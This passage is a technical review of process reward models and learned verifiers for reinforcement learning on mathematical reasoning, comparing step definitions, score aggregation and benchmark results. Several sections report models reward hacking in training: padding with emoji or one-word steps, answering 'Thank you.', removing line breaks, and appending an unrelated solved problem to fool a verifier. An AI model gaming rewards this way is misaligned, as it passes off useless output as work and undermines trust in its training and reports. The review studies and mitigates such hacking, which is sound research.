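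To solve hard problems, DeepSeek combined this model with an extensive search. The search started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, for a total of 4,096 analyses. The model then revised the best proofs to address the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 of its analyses. The system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. It also solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded these proofs, so the scores do not depend on the verifier being right.

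The results show that a learned verifier without fixed steps can support reinforcement learning on difficult reasoning. We can't tell from them whether it works better than a PRM would have, because DeepSeek did not train one for comparison, and the search and the base model also contributed to the results.

### Whether naming a fault is judging a step

DeepSeek's verifier does judge steps in a looser sense. Its instructions are to present the key steps of the proof, or the steps it doubted, and to analyse whether each is accurate. It chooses these steps separately for every proof, without a given definition of a step.

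For the class-average solution, its analysis might point out that the sum includes an 80 in place of one of the two scores of 100, which makes the total 20 points too small. This identifies a specific part of the solution as wrong, as a PRM does when it gives line 3 a low score. But the statement would be just as accurate if someone joined lines 2 and 3 or split line 3 in half. People often discuss mistakes this way without agreeing on where steps begin and end. DeepSeek had difficulty explicitly defining a fine-grained step, but a verifier that can describe an error in words doesn't need that definition.

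A list of faults can also express things that step scores cannot. Suppose a proof about all whole numbers covers only the even ones. Every line may be correct, but the proof fails because the odd case is missing. A PRM would have to assign that fault to a step that didn't cause it, probably the conclusion, whereas a verifier that writes an analysis can state that a case is missing.

The list does not include a score for each part of the solution. The proof-writing model receives one reward for the entire proof, so training reinforces or discourages its good and bad passages together. DeepSeek avoids having to define steps partly by giving up separate rewards for each part.

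*Hard2Verify* (2025) suggests how much information a single score for a whole solution discards. In this benchmark, people labelled 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent competition problems. More than half of the steps written by Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. A pass-or-fail verdict would give the other 68 the same mark. DeepSeek's middle score helps only with solutions that are nearly right. Its reward for self-analysis can still distinguish between failed attempts, but it trains the model to recognise bad proofs rather than to write better ones.

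The model does get more specific feedback when it revises a proof, because its input then includes the reported faults and their locations. This text may be enough to repair a particular proof, but it isn't part of the reward, so the training algorithm doesn't use it to determine which tokens to make more or less likely.

### Checking whole proofs or pieces of them

Even if a verifier needs no definition of a step, it may do better when told to check one part of a proof at a time. A verifier that judges a whole solution at once can miss local errors in a long text. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs that all contained critical errors. It accepted seven of them, although a considerably weaker model had written the proofs. Neither taking a majority vote over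 five judgments nor giving GPT-5 a correct solution for comparison solved the problem.

A majority vote works poorly if errors are hard to see, because most of the judgments will miss them. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, instead reject a proof if any of several checks finds a critical error. They compared repeated checks of the whole proof with checks that focus on pieces of it. In their progressive method, the verifier checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. The cuts are mechanical and ignore the logic of the proof. The verifier always sees the full text but judges only the piece in question.

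Each score below is the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Token counts are averages per proof, adjusted for the lower price of input tokens.

| Method | GPT-5-mini, score | GPT-5-mini, tokens | Qwen3-30B-A3B, score | Qwen3-30B-A3B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | 0.78 | 2,976 | 0.52 | 3,089 |
| Twelve checks of the whole proof | 0.87 | 35,676 | 0.77 | 40,667 |
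| Whole, halves and quarters | 0.85 | 7,147 | 0.79 | 11,680 |

Checking the proof in pieces did about as well as twelve checks of the whole proof and used between a fifth and a third of the tokens. Part of the saving comes from stopping at the first error found, which repeated checks of the whole proof could also do. With GPT-5-mini, twelve checks used twelve times as many tokens as one, so all of them evidently ran even when an early one had found an error. The progressive method stops at that point and used only 2.4 times as many tokens as a single check.

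Another method from Huang and colleagues better tests whether dividing a proof helps. It splits the proof into pieces of a few lines and checks each piece once. They found that this detected errors better than repeatedly checking the whole proof with similar compute, though its performance varied with the set of proofs. Focusing the verifier on individual pieces therefore seems to help even when the divisions have no logical basis, which agrees with the earlier evidence that crude divisions often work well enough.

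Stricter checking also rejects more sound proofs. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, the progressive method raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 68% to 84%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 86%. Huang and colleagues then examined rejected proofs that were labeled correct in the benchmark. For Gemini 3 Pro, 8 of 10 such rejections identified a critical error that the human graders had missed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model, 18 of 20 were nonsense. Invented faults are thus mainly a problem with weaker verifiers, and it is dangerous to let those verifiers reject a proof on the basis of any single objection.

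They also used the methods to help Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the 2025 olympiad, which is scored out of 42. The model scored 13 without verification, 17 with twelve checks of the whole proof and 22 with the progressive method, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the twelve checks. Four of the five points separating the two methods came from one problem, so this is only weak evidence for checking proofs in pieces.

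Mahdavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They had a model divide each proof into steps, judged the steps one by one, and accepted the proof only if every step passed. The proofs this method accepted were correct more often than those accepted by whole-proof judgment, but it rejected so many correct proofs that its overall accuracy was lower. They blame the requirement that every step pass, and suggest that a better way of combining the verdicts might help.

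The number of pieces may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of sound pieces, independently each time. A sound proof then has an 87% chance of passing seven checks, the most the progressive method makes in the table, but only a 67% chance of passing twenty. The same problem arises when a PRM multiplies its step scores. Dividing a proof more finely makes each error easier to see but gives the verifier more chances to reject a sound piece, so the best piece size depends on how reliable the verifier is.

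*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tests a verifier that can change the steps as it works. The verifier divides a proof into deductions and tries to write out each one in full, recording which facts come from the proof and which from elsewhere. If a deduction contains several substantial inferences, the verifier splits it further. It leaves open any deduction it cannot complete, and rejects a proof as flawed only if it can identify a specific error or if it stops making progress.

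On 21 research-level proofs, this verifier and a simpler method that checked one sentence at a time each judged 18 correctly. Two methods that judged the whole proof at once averaged 16 and 15.3. The verifier caught all ten flawed proofs but rejected three sound ones, mostly because it lacked information about the conventions of a specialised field. The sentence-by-sentence method missed one flawed proof and rejected two sound ones.

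These differences amount to two or three proofs. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when asked to find flaws in the whole proof, but suspects that it had seen material about these public problems during training. If it had not, this result would favour judging whole solutions. The results are consistent with a benefit from checking proofs in pieces, but they give no reason to think that carefully chosen steps work better than sentences.

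### Verdicts that do not depend on the reasoning

A verifier trained only on whole-solution verdicts may learn to predict them without following the argument. Mahdavi and colleagues showed how easy this can be by testing a simple rule on proofs labelled by people. The rule calls a proof correct only if the problem does not contain the word "triangle" and the proof contains three hyphens in a row. It was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because the models that wrote the best proofs often separated sections with hyphens.

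Such clues make the first term of the inequality behind TIPS small. If the verifier can guess the outcome before it reasons, its reasoning need not contain any information about the steps. Mahdavi and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained a 30-billion-parameter model to predict the verdicts. Its F1 on a separate set of proofs rose from 37 to 69. But when it judged solutions to problems with known answers, the share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%. They suspect that it had mostly learned to recognise poor proof style, such as missing justifications, and to reject more often.

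Using the same model to write and check proofs adds another risk. During the development of *QED* (2026), a system for proving open problems, a model often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs, even when it checked them in a separate session. DeepSeek's final system also uses one model for both jobs. Its verification training may reduce the problem, and the experts' grades show that its best competition proofs were sound, but most users would have no experts to check its proofs.

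Models can also learn to exploit whole-solution verdicts when they train against them. In an experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), a model learned to fail at the problem it was given and then append a different problem with a correct solution. The verifier read the entire response and gave it full marks. Removing the steps eliminated one way to manipulate the reward, but the model still controlled the text that the verifier judged.

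## Reinforcement learning when the model controls its own steps

During reinforcement learning, a model controls where its own steps end, so it can change how many scores it receives without changing its reasoning. If steps end at double line breaks, adding a blank line in the middle of a calculation produces an extra score, and leaving blank lines out produces fewer. Whether either change increases the total reward depends on how the training combines the scores.

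Suppose a PRM gives a step 0.2 if it contains a new mistake and 0.9 otherwise, whatever the step's length. The table applies these scores to the flawed class-average solution, which goes wrong in line 3, and to a correct solution.

| Solution | Steps | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed, five lines as written | 5 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| Flawed, lines 1 and 2 split into ten steps | 13 | 11.0 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
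| Flawed, no line breaks | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct, five lines | 5 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Under the sum, the 13-step flawed solution receives more than twice the reward of the correct one. Averaging reduces the problem by keeping a flawed solution's reward below 0.9, but splitting its sound passages into more steps still raises the reward toward that limit. The minimum stays at 0.2 however the solution is divided.

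That protection fails if the PRM misses mistakes in long steps. If it scored the whole flawed solution 0.6 as a single step, leaving out the breaks would triple the minimum. Real PRMs also wrongly give some sound steps low scores, and a solution with more steps is more likely to contain such a step. The minimum therefore somewhat favours a few large steps, whereas the sum favours many small ones.

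### Training on summed scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for correct answers and added a PRM's score at the end of every step. The model became less accurate than the same model rewarded only for correct answers, and it wrote longer solutions with many more steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote short instructions such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, and later steps that consisted of an emoji or a single word. These later steps scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but they still added to the total, which reached 146.42, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

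Gao and colleagues altered correct solutions and rescored them to confirm the incentive. Adding nonsense steps at the end or repeating a middle step raised the total reward above the original's, even with a length penalty. Repeating the last sentence enough times also raised the reward when it was normalised for length.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) directly compared summing step scores with taking their minimum. They trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels, then used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, with steps ending at double line breaks. When they summed the scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics tests had fallen from 39.5% before training to about 30%. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

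Their method, PURE, changes each score before adding it up:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the PRM's score for step i, and T is a temperature, set to 0.1. The lowest score gets nearly all the weight, so the sum of the changed scores is close to the minimum. For the flawed solution in the earlier table, the sum is 0.20 with five steps and 0.21 with 13. The table below shows average accuracy on the five tests.

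| Model | Before training | Correct answers only | PRM only, minimum | PRM, minimum, with a tenth of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

Training with the PRM alone worked about as well as training with rewards for correct answers, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH500 with about 30% as many updates. The failed and successful runs used the same PRM and the same line breaks, so badly defined steps alone cannot explain the collapse. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning with a PRM requires a good definition of a step first.

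The 53.3 is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 points of its five-point lead over correct answers alone come from AMC 2023, a 40-problem test on which accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60.0%. The average lead on the other four tests is 0.6 points. The smaller leads on the other two models are spread more evenly. Cheng and colleagues also report the best checkpoint from each run, which favors the PRM-only runs because they later broke down.

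Using the minimum has a drawback when the model corrects its own mistakes. Steps up to the worst one all receive the minimum as their return, and later steps receive almost nothing. If the model noticed and fixed the miscopied sum in the class-average problem, the minimum would still be 0.2 and the fix would earn no credit.

### Outputs with one step or none

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites reports of models exploiting rewards by writing many unnecessary steps or extremely few. Cheng and colleagues also saw outputs with very few steps, but summing rewards did not cause them.

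When the reward was the sum of the PRM's step scores, the model learned to plan without solving. For one trigonometry problem, it wrote seven steps, each with a heading, that recommended identities and simplifications but never substituted the numbers. The PRM gave such planning steps high scores, so training on the sum made them more likely and made flawed solution steps less likely.

The one-step outputs came from a different choice in the training method. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, the typical reward of other attempts at the same problem, so that only better-than-usual attempts become more likely. Cheng and colleagues tried subtracting the average score per step from every step, so responses with more steps had more subtracted in total. If two responses each score 0.8 in total and the baseline is 0.1 per step, the one with five steps ends up with 0.3 and the one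 with a single step ends up with 0.7.

The model learned to stop writing double line breaks. This case shows the danger specific to PRMs most clearly, because the model raised its reward by changing its formatting. In one example, it worked through a long triangle problem in a single "step" and got √545, although the correct answer is 30. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem with a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.

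The outputs with no steps appeared when the PRM was the only source of reward. Even with the minimum, the model eventually answered problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. Cheng and colleagues explain that the PRM processes text from left to right, so it scores a step without information about whether anything will follow. A polite phrase contains no mathematical error, so it can score well as a step even though it is useless as a complete answer.

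This happened at update 270 in the reported run, and all the PRM-only experiments eventually ended in reward hacking. That supports DeepSeek's claim that hacking is inevitable, at least when no other reward is based on the result. Training under the minimum was stable when a tenth of the problems had correct answers to check against.

Checking answers is not a complete safeguard either. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores, training on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at update 365 even though it also rewarded correct answers. From update 361, long and highly repetitive responses passed the answer check, and the many rewards they earned caused the collapse. Withholding the correctness reward from such responses hardly helped, because the model learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

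A reward can also favour fewer steps by design. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues argue that using the minimum step score can put too much weight on a harmless detour. They instead take a weighted average of the step scores and divide it by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps, to discourage long traces. If every step scores 0.9, the reward is 0.44 for five steps and 0.23 for 50. Dividing the same text into five steps instead of 50 therefore nearly doubles the reward, which rewards the model for leaving out step boundaries.

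In their experiments, the weighted average gave higher accuracy and shorter traces than the plain average, the minimum or the maximum. The maximum barely improved accuracy, as expected, because a single good step is enough to earn a high reward. These results support combining scores more carefully, but a token penalty would discourage length without rewarding the model for changing its line breaks.

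### Whether step rewards improve on outcome rewards

A developer who can check final answers needs step rewards to do more than avoid collapse. They must also do better than outcome rewards alone, and the evidence that they do is mixed. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) concludes that process rewards help less in reinforcement learning than in choosing among finished solutions.

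*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports that none of the process rewards it tested gave a useful training signal, at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. The experiments divided traces at sentence ends, line breaks or explicit step tags, and took rewards from a judging model, from rules that checked intermediate values, or from the model's uncertainty. Where plausible rewards existed, they differed greatly between linear algebra and logical inference. This agrees with DeepSeek's worry about general reasoning, but the paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of designing a reward for each step, which changing how the traces were divided did not solve.

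The results are better when the reward measures progress towards a known answer. *PACR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) rewards a step by how much it raises the log-probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, so it needs no separate PRM. Steps end at line breaks or sentence ends, and any fragment shorter than five tokens joins the step before it, so the model cannot add steps by writing very short fragments.

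When this reward was added to an outcome reward, accuracy averaged over five mathematics tests and three runs rose from 41.7% to 44.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, from 49.6% to 52.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 54.6% to 57.6% for Qwen3-4B. Much of the improvement comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without that test, the gains are 0.6, 0.4 and 2.1 percentage points.

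The same group extended the method to questions about images in *PDCR* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). They point out that steps that read information from an image are rarer than steps that reason in text, and that comparing both kinds on one scale distorts their rewards. PDCR measures how much less likely a step becomes when a blank image replaces the real one. It uses this to sort the steps into two groups, then scales the rewards within each group. The table shows average accuracy on seven tests. The method in the resampling column also uses only outcome rewards, but draws new attempts until each group of attempts contains both right and wrong answers.

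| Model | Outcome rewards | Outcome rewards with resampling | PACR | PDCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.6 | 44.1 | 44.4 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.5 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.3 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 59.1 |

PACR beats resampling by only 0.1 to 0.3 points, so on these tasks most of its small benefit may come from providing a training signal when every attempt in a group gets the same outcome. PDCR's lead of 0.7 to 1.1 points is more consistent. Sorting the steps at random removed most or all of PDCR's advantage over PACR, which suggests that the kind of step matters. Both methods use the same simple rule for where steps end, so PDCR's improvement over PACR came from treating steps differently after dividing them.

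Differences this small could be noise between training runs, and the table doesn't report the spread across random seeds. A video-reasoning study shows why that spread matters. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?*, Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about simulated collisions. The model wrote each step on its own line in a fixed format, with a sub-question, an answer, and the video frames and region that supported the answer. Reference steps came from executable programs, so the usual doubts about what counts as a step hardly applied.

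The process rewards measured whether the model cited the right region, whether each step was necessary for the answer, and whether the steps were in a valid order. Accuracy was 86.7% with these rewards, averaged over two seeds, and 87.0% without them, averaged over three. Overlap between the cited and correct regions was 0.017 higher with process rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. This gain may be due to chance, since two runs without process rewards differed by 0.015 when only the random seed changed.

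Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy say they had too few runs to rule out a small benefit. Giving each step's tokens their own share of the process reward at full weight lowered accuracy to 84.2%. Clearly defined steps are therefore not enough to make step rewards useful.

### Rewards for steps that sound right

A PRM can also mislead training by approving wrong steps that look plausible. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of solutions are correct throughout, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps. A PRM trained on such data to label each step separately tends to reward fluent, locally plausible text. On PRMBench, a strong open PRM accepted 95.4% of correct steps but also 69.3% of wrong ones.

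Reinforcement learning magnifies these errors. The standard formulation maximises the reward while penalising departures from the original model. The best policy then multiplies the original probability of a step by exp(r/β), up to a common factor, where r is the step's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, overrating a wrong step by 0.5 multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 148. Wrongly rejecting a good step does less harm if the model can find another good one.

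Agrawal and colleagues' PRISM method trains the PRM to score a correct step above a wrong one when both follow the same text. This reduced the share of wrong steps accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, while the share of correct steps rejected rose from 4.3% to 12.7%. To get enough difficult comparisons, the researchers also take a later step from the same solution and treat it as wrong at an earlier point. For example, the correct root of a quadratic equation counts as an error if it appears before the intermediate work.

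That technique makes the PRM's judgment depend on how much reasoning belongs in one step. A strong model may skip steps that PRM800K's solutions write out, and the PRM could penalise it even when its reasoning is valid. A PRM that is better at judging plausible mistakes may be more sensitive to step size.

The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than the evidence from PRMBench. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PRISM instead of the original PRM, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 42.5% on GSM8K and from 14.2% to 15.8% on MATH500, but fell slightly on two harder tests. PRISM looks like a better PRM on the easier tests. However, their table has no model rewarded only for correct final answers, so the comparison cannot show that PRISM improves on an outcome reward.

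### Which hacks better steps would prevent

Some reward hacking results from badly defined steps, and some can occur with any learned reward. If every trace were perfectly divided into steps before the PRM scored it, the model could no longer gain by omitting double line breaks, and single words or emoji would no longer count as steps. Repeating a correct calculation would still increase the total reward if step scores are summed, because each repetition is a real step. Planning without solving, answering "Thank you." and writing plausible mistakes could also still earn high scores, because the PRM misjudges them however the trace is divided.

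Developers can remove much of the model's control over steps without a perfect way to identify them. They can cut traces at a fixed number of tokens, so that line breaks and tags no longer determine where steps end. In experiments by Liu, Ye and colleagues, this scored less than three points below more careful cuts. The model can still create more pieces by adding text, so it still matters how the scores are combined.

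Rewarding progress deals with padding more directly, because the intermediate values cancel when the changes are added up, so extra steps add nothing to the total. Gao and colleagues use a similar idea in their Delta method, which replaces each score with the difference between neighbouring scores. Their other method, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, Clip gives the flawed class-average solution a score of −0.3 whether it has one step, five or 13. Gao and colleagues report that both methods stabilised training in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

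Neither method makes the PRM's judgments more accurate. Clip also gives an empty response a score of zero, the highest possible, so it needs an outcome reward alongside it. PACR loses some of the protection that progress rewards offer, because it rescales its rewards so that none are negative, and a useless step can then earn a small bonus. This apparently did little harm in the image experiments, since models trained with PACR wrote shorter reasoning than models trained on outcomes alone.

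Another response is to count step scores only when they agree with the outcome. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes one such method, Posterior-GRPO, which makes the process reward for a program depend on the result of running it. A polite phrase or an unfinished plan then receives no reward. The filter does not stop a model from padding a correct solution, and if every attempt at a hard problem fails, it discards the step scores that could have distinguished better failures from worse ones.

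Retraining the PRM on the model's latest attempts, as DeepSeek did with its verifier for whole proofs, can correct its weaknesses as the model finds them. PRIME, a method from 2025, reduces the work of retraining. It learns token-level rewards from outcome labels, so it can update its reward model during training without anyone labelling or even defining steps. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a PRIME model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 48.9%, only slightly above the 48.3% they obtained by rewarding correct answers alone.

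## Long reasoning traces, other subjects and agents

DeepSeek's objection concerns general reasoning, but most experiments on step boundaries used short solutions to mathematics problems. Before Xiong and colleagues taught their models to mark steps, a typical solution had about ten paragraphs of roughly 70 tokens each. They observed that most open models that reason at length before answering produce more than 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each when their output is split at double line breaks. They expected self-marked steps to be especially useful for these models but lacked the computing resources to try them.

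### What a paragraph holds in a long trace

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, examined what these small steps contain. They divided traces at double line breaks and labelled each paragraph by the mental operations in it. The 17 labels include deducing a result, proposing a hypothesis, switching to another approach and checking earlier work. People labelled 9,841 of the 277,534 paragraphs and a language model labelled the rest. The model's labels agreed well with experts' labels overall (Cohen's kappa 0.81), but less well when every label counted equally (0.59), because the model did worse on rare labels. Traces on AIME problems averaged about 191 paragraphs.

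In this corpus, 82.2% of the paragraphs had exactly one label, so a paragraph seldom mixes different kinds of work. But a paragraph with one label may still be an incomplete step. A fragment such as "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" would also get one label, and the shorter a piece is, the more likely it is to have only one. The figure addresses the concern that steps are too large, but with pieces of 30 tokens, the more likely problem is that they are too small to judge.

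Chen and colleagues also divided 100 traces by sentence instead of by paragraph, which gave 1.63 times as many pieces. The main differences between successful and failed traces stayed broadly the same, so the choice between paragraphs and sentences matters little for describing how models reason. However, labelling every sentence with rollouts would take 63% more compute than labelling every paragraph.

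A cutting rule that works for one model can also fail on another. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) reports a preregistered attempt to reproduce a method that predicts whether an answer is right. At the end of each step, the method samples five continuations and measures how much their answers vary. It doesn't use a PRM, but it needs step boundaries, as rollout labelling does. Cochran cut at blank lines and excluded problems that yielded fewer than two usable steps. This removed no problems for a model distilled from R1, but 14.0% of GSM8K problems for a Mistral model.

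This happened because the rule required blank lines between steps, but the prompt asked only for each step on its own line, and Mistral usually left out the blank lines. Cutting at single line breaks would have given Mistral's solutions a median of 8 steps instead of 2. Cochran calls this a defect in the protocol, and it would be easy to fix. But a developer who tested the rule only on the Qwen model, which lost less than 2% of problems, might never have noticed it.

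The same study shows why requiring every step to pass a test works badly on longer traces. The original method classifies a solution as reliable if the variation among answers never rises from one step to the next. On GSM8K, 56.3% of the Qwen model's solutions met this condition, compared with 1.3% of those from the model distilled from R1. A longer trace has more chances to fail, although a 600-token limit also cut off many of the distilled model's traces. The number of rises still helped predict correctness for both models.

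### Traces that correct themselves

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5, and writes this trace:

1. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5.
2. So the answer is 33 + 20 = 53.
3. Wait, 15 is a multiple of both, so I have counted some numbers twice.
4. Maybe I should list them all.
5. No, it's quicker to subtract the multiples of 15, and there are 6 of those.
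6. 53 − 6 = 47.

The trace's final answer is right, but a verifier asked for the first wrong step would return step 2, just as it would for a trace that stopped there and answered 53. That output leaves out step 3, arguably the most valuable step. It is also unclear whether step 2 should stay marked as wrong, because step 6 correctly reuses 53 as a subtotal. Step 4 is neither correct nor incorrect.

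Moving the step boundaries would not help much. If steps 2 and 3 were one step, it would contain both a mistake and its retraction, and an annotator would still have to choose a label. A prefix value handles the trace better because it can rise again after the retraction.

Real traces can be harder to judge. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one about two capacitors in series, each with a margin of error. The model combines the two errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and gets 4.33 picofarads. It then tries adding the errors directly and gets 6. Both methods are standard, the first for independent errors and the second for the worst case. An annotator has to decide which method the question requires before calling the first calculation wrong.

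Giving credit for every "wait" would be a mistake too. Chen and colleagues found that the checks models make after reaching an answer are mostly superficial and rarely lead to real changes, though prompting for deeper reflection fixed 43 of 62 cases where self-correction had failed. A reward for progress would give an empty check almost no credit, whereas a PRM that had only learned to give high scores to text that looks like careful checking would reward it.

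### PRMs against majority voting

*Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a PRM could choose among solutions by R1 and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The researchers sampled 8 to 64 solutions to each problem from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a Chinese olympiad. They scored every step with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, then one of the strongest open PRMs, and selected the solution whose lowest step score was highest.

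Feng and colleagues compared a PRM with majority voting on such models 24 times. The PRM tied 17 times, lost five times and won twice, and each difference was only about one problem. They conclude that current PRMs do worse than majority voting, but these results are closer to a draw. The PRM still had room to improve on the vote. With 64 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, each model found the right answer at least once for 93.3% of the problems, but both the PRM and the vote chose correctly for only 76.7%.

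The number of steps could explain this failure, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. If a PRM wrongly gives a low score to 1% of sound steps, a sound trace with 150 steps has a 78% chance of containing at least one false alarm, compared with 10% for a solution with 10 steps. A successful trace may also contain a real mistake that the model later corrected. In both cases the minimum step score is a poor indicator of whether the answer is right. This explanation applies only if the PRM scored the full traces, and Feng and colleagues do not specify whether it scored those or only the final solutions.

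The PRM may also have been a weaker judge than the models it was judging. On ProcessBench, R1 and QwQ-32B scored 83.5 and 83.7 without being trained as verifiers, while the PRM scored 78.3. All verifiers on ProcessBench use the same step boundaries, so the boundaries cannot explain the gap. R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it could solve and 69% of solutions to problems it could not. Some of that difference must arise because solutions to harder problems are harder to judge, but it suggests that a verifier has trouble assessing work beyond its own ability.

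When Feng and colleagues had each reasoning model rerank its own solutions, the reranking beat majority voting in 13 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other 11. The models may still be unreliable judges of their own solutions. On one olympiad problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were correct.

A third possible explanation, which Zou and colleagues favour, is that the traces differ from the PRMs' training data. Reasoning models produce a long, disorderly trace and then a tidy final response, and most PRMs had been trained on text that resembles the final response. To test PRMs on traces, Zou and colleagues had several of them each select 1,000 examples from a collection of 59,000, then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table shows the accuracy of the trained models. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions.

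| Who chose the training examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM | 13.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring traces | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring final responses | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| People | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 33.3 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

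*Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, the oldest of these, did no better than random selection. The larger PRM selected slightly better examples when it scored only the final responses, without the traces, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence of the mismatch. The improvement amounts to one AIME problem, four MATH500 problems and three GPQA questions. Final responses are also both more familiar to the PRM and more neatly divided, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar text from that of badly divided steps.

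### Scoring the steps and the whole trace

ReasonFlux-PRM, the PRM that Zou and colleagues built for long traces, combines scores for the steps with a score for the trace as a whole. Each step's training score has three parts:

- how closely the step resembles the corresponding step of the final response;
- how sound GPT-4o considers it in context;
- how well it follows from the step before, compared with steps taken from unrelated traces.

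The first part is awkward to apply to long traces because its formula compares the first step of the trace with the first step of the response, and so on, which assumes that both have the same number of steps. A trace of 150 paragraphs that leads to a ten-step answer doesn't fit this assumption. Abandoned approaches also tend not to resemble anything in the final response, so any credit they get depends on GPT-4o's judgment.

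For the whole-trace score, GPT-4o summarises the trace's strategy as a template. Another model then tries to solve the problem several times by following the template, and the score is the fraction of attempts that succeed. Computing it doesn't require dividing the trace into steps. In the earlier example, the template might be to count the multiples of each number and subtract the overlap. The detour through 53 would then not affect the score, because the template describes only the method.

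ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both step scores and whole-trace scores. It ranks traces by the average step score plus a weighted whole-trace score. A model trained on the examples it selected did better than one trained on examples selected by people on three of the four tests, and equally well on the fourth. These results may overstate its performance because they may combine scores from different weight settings. In the experiments that varied the weight, no single setting produced both the reported 40.0 on AIME 2024 and the reported 84.8 on MATH500.

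Those tests also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the whole-trace score. When that score had a weight of 0.1, so that selection depended almost entirely on the step scores, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 6.7%, well below random selection. Raising the weight to 0.8 increased accuracy to 33.3%. The difference is only a few problems, but accuracy on MATH500 also rose, from 81.2% to 83.6%. Zou and colleagues did not test the whole-trace score alone, so it remains unclear how much the step scores contribute.

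The PRM also helped in reinforcement learning, where Zou and colleagues combined its score with an outcome reward. Compared with the outcome reward alone, this raised average accuracy on the same four tests by 3.8 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and by 5.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. An older PRM of the same size, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, added 0.8 and 2.2 points. The newer PRM's gains are larger than most that other step rewards have achieved over outcome rewards.

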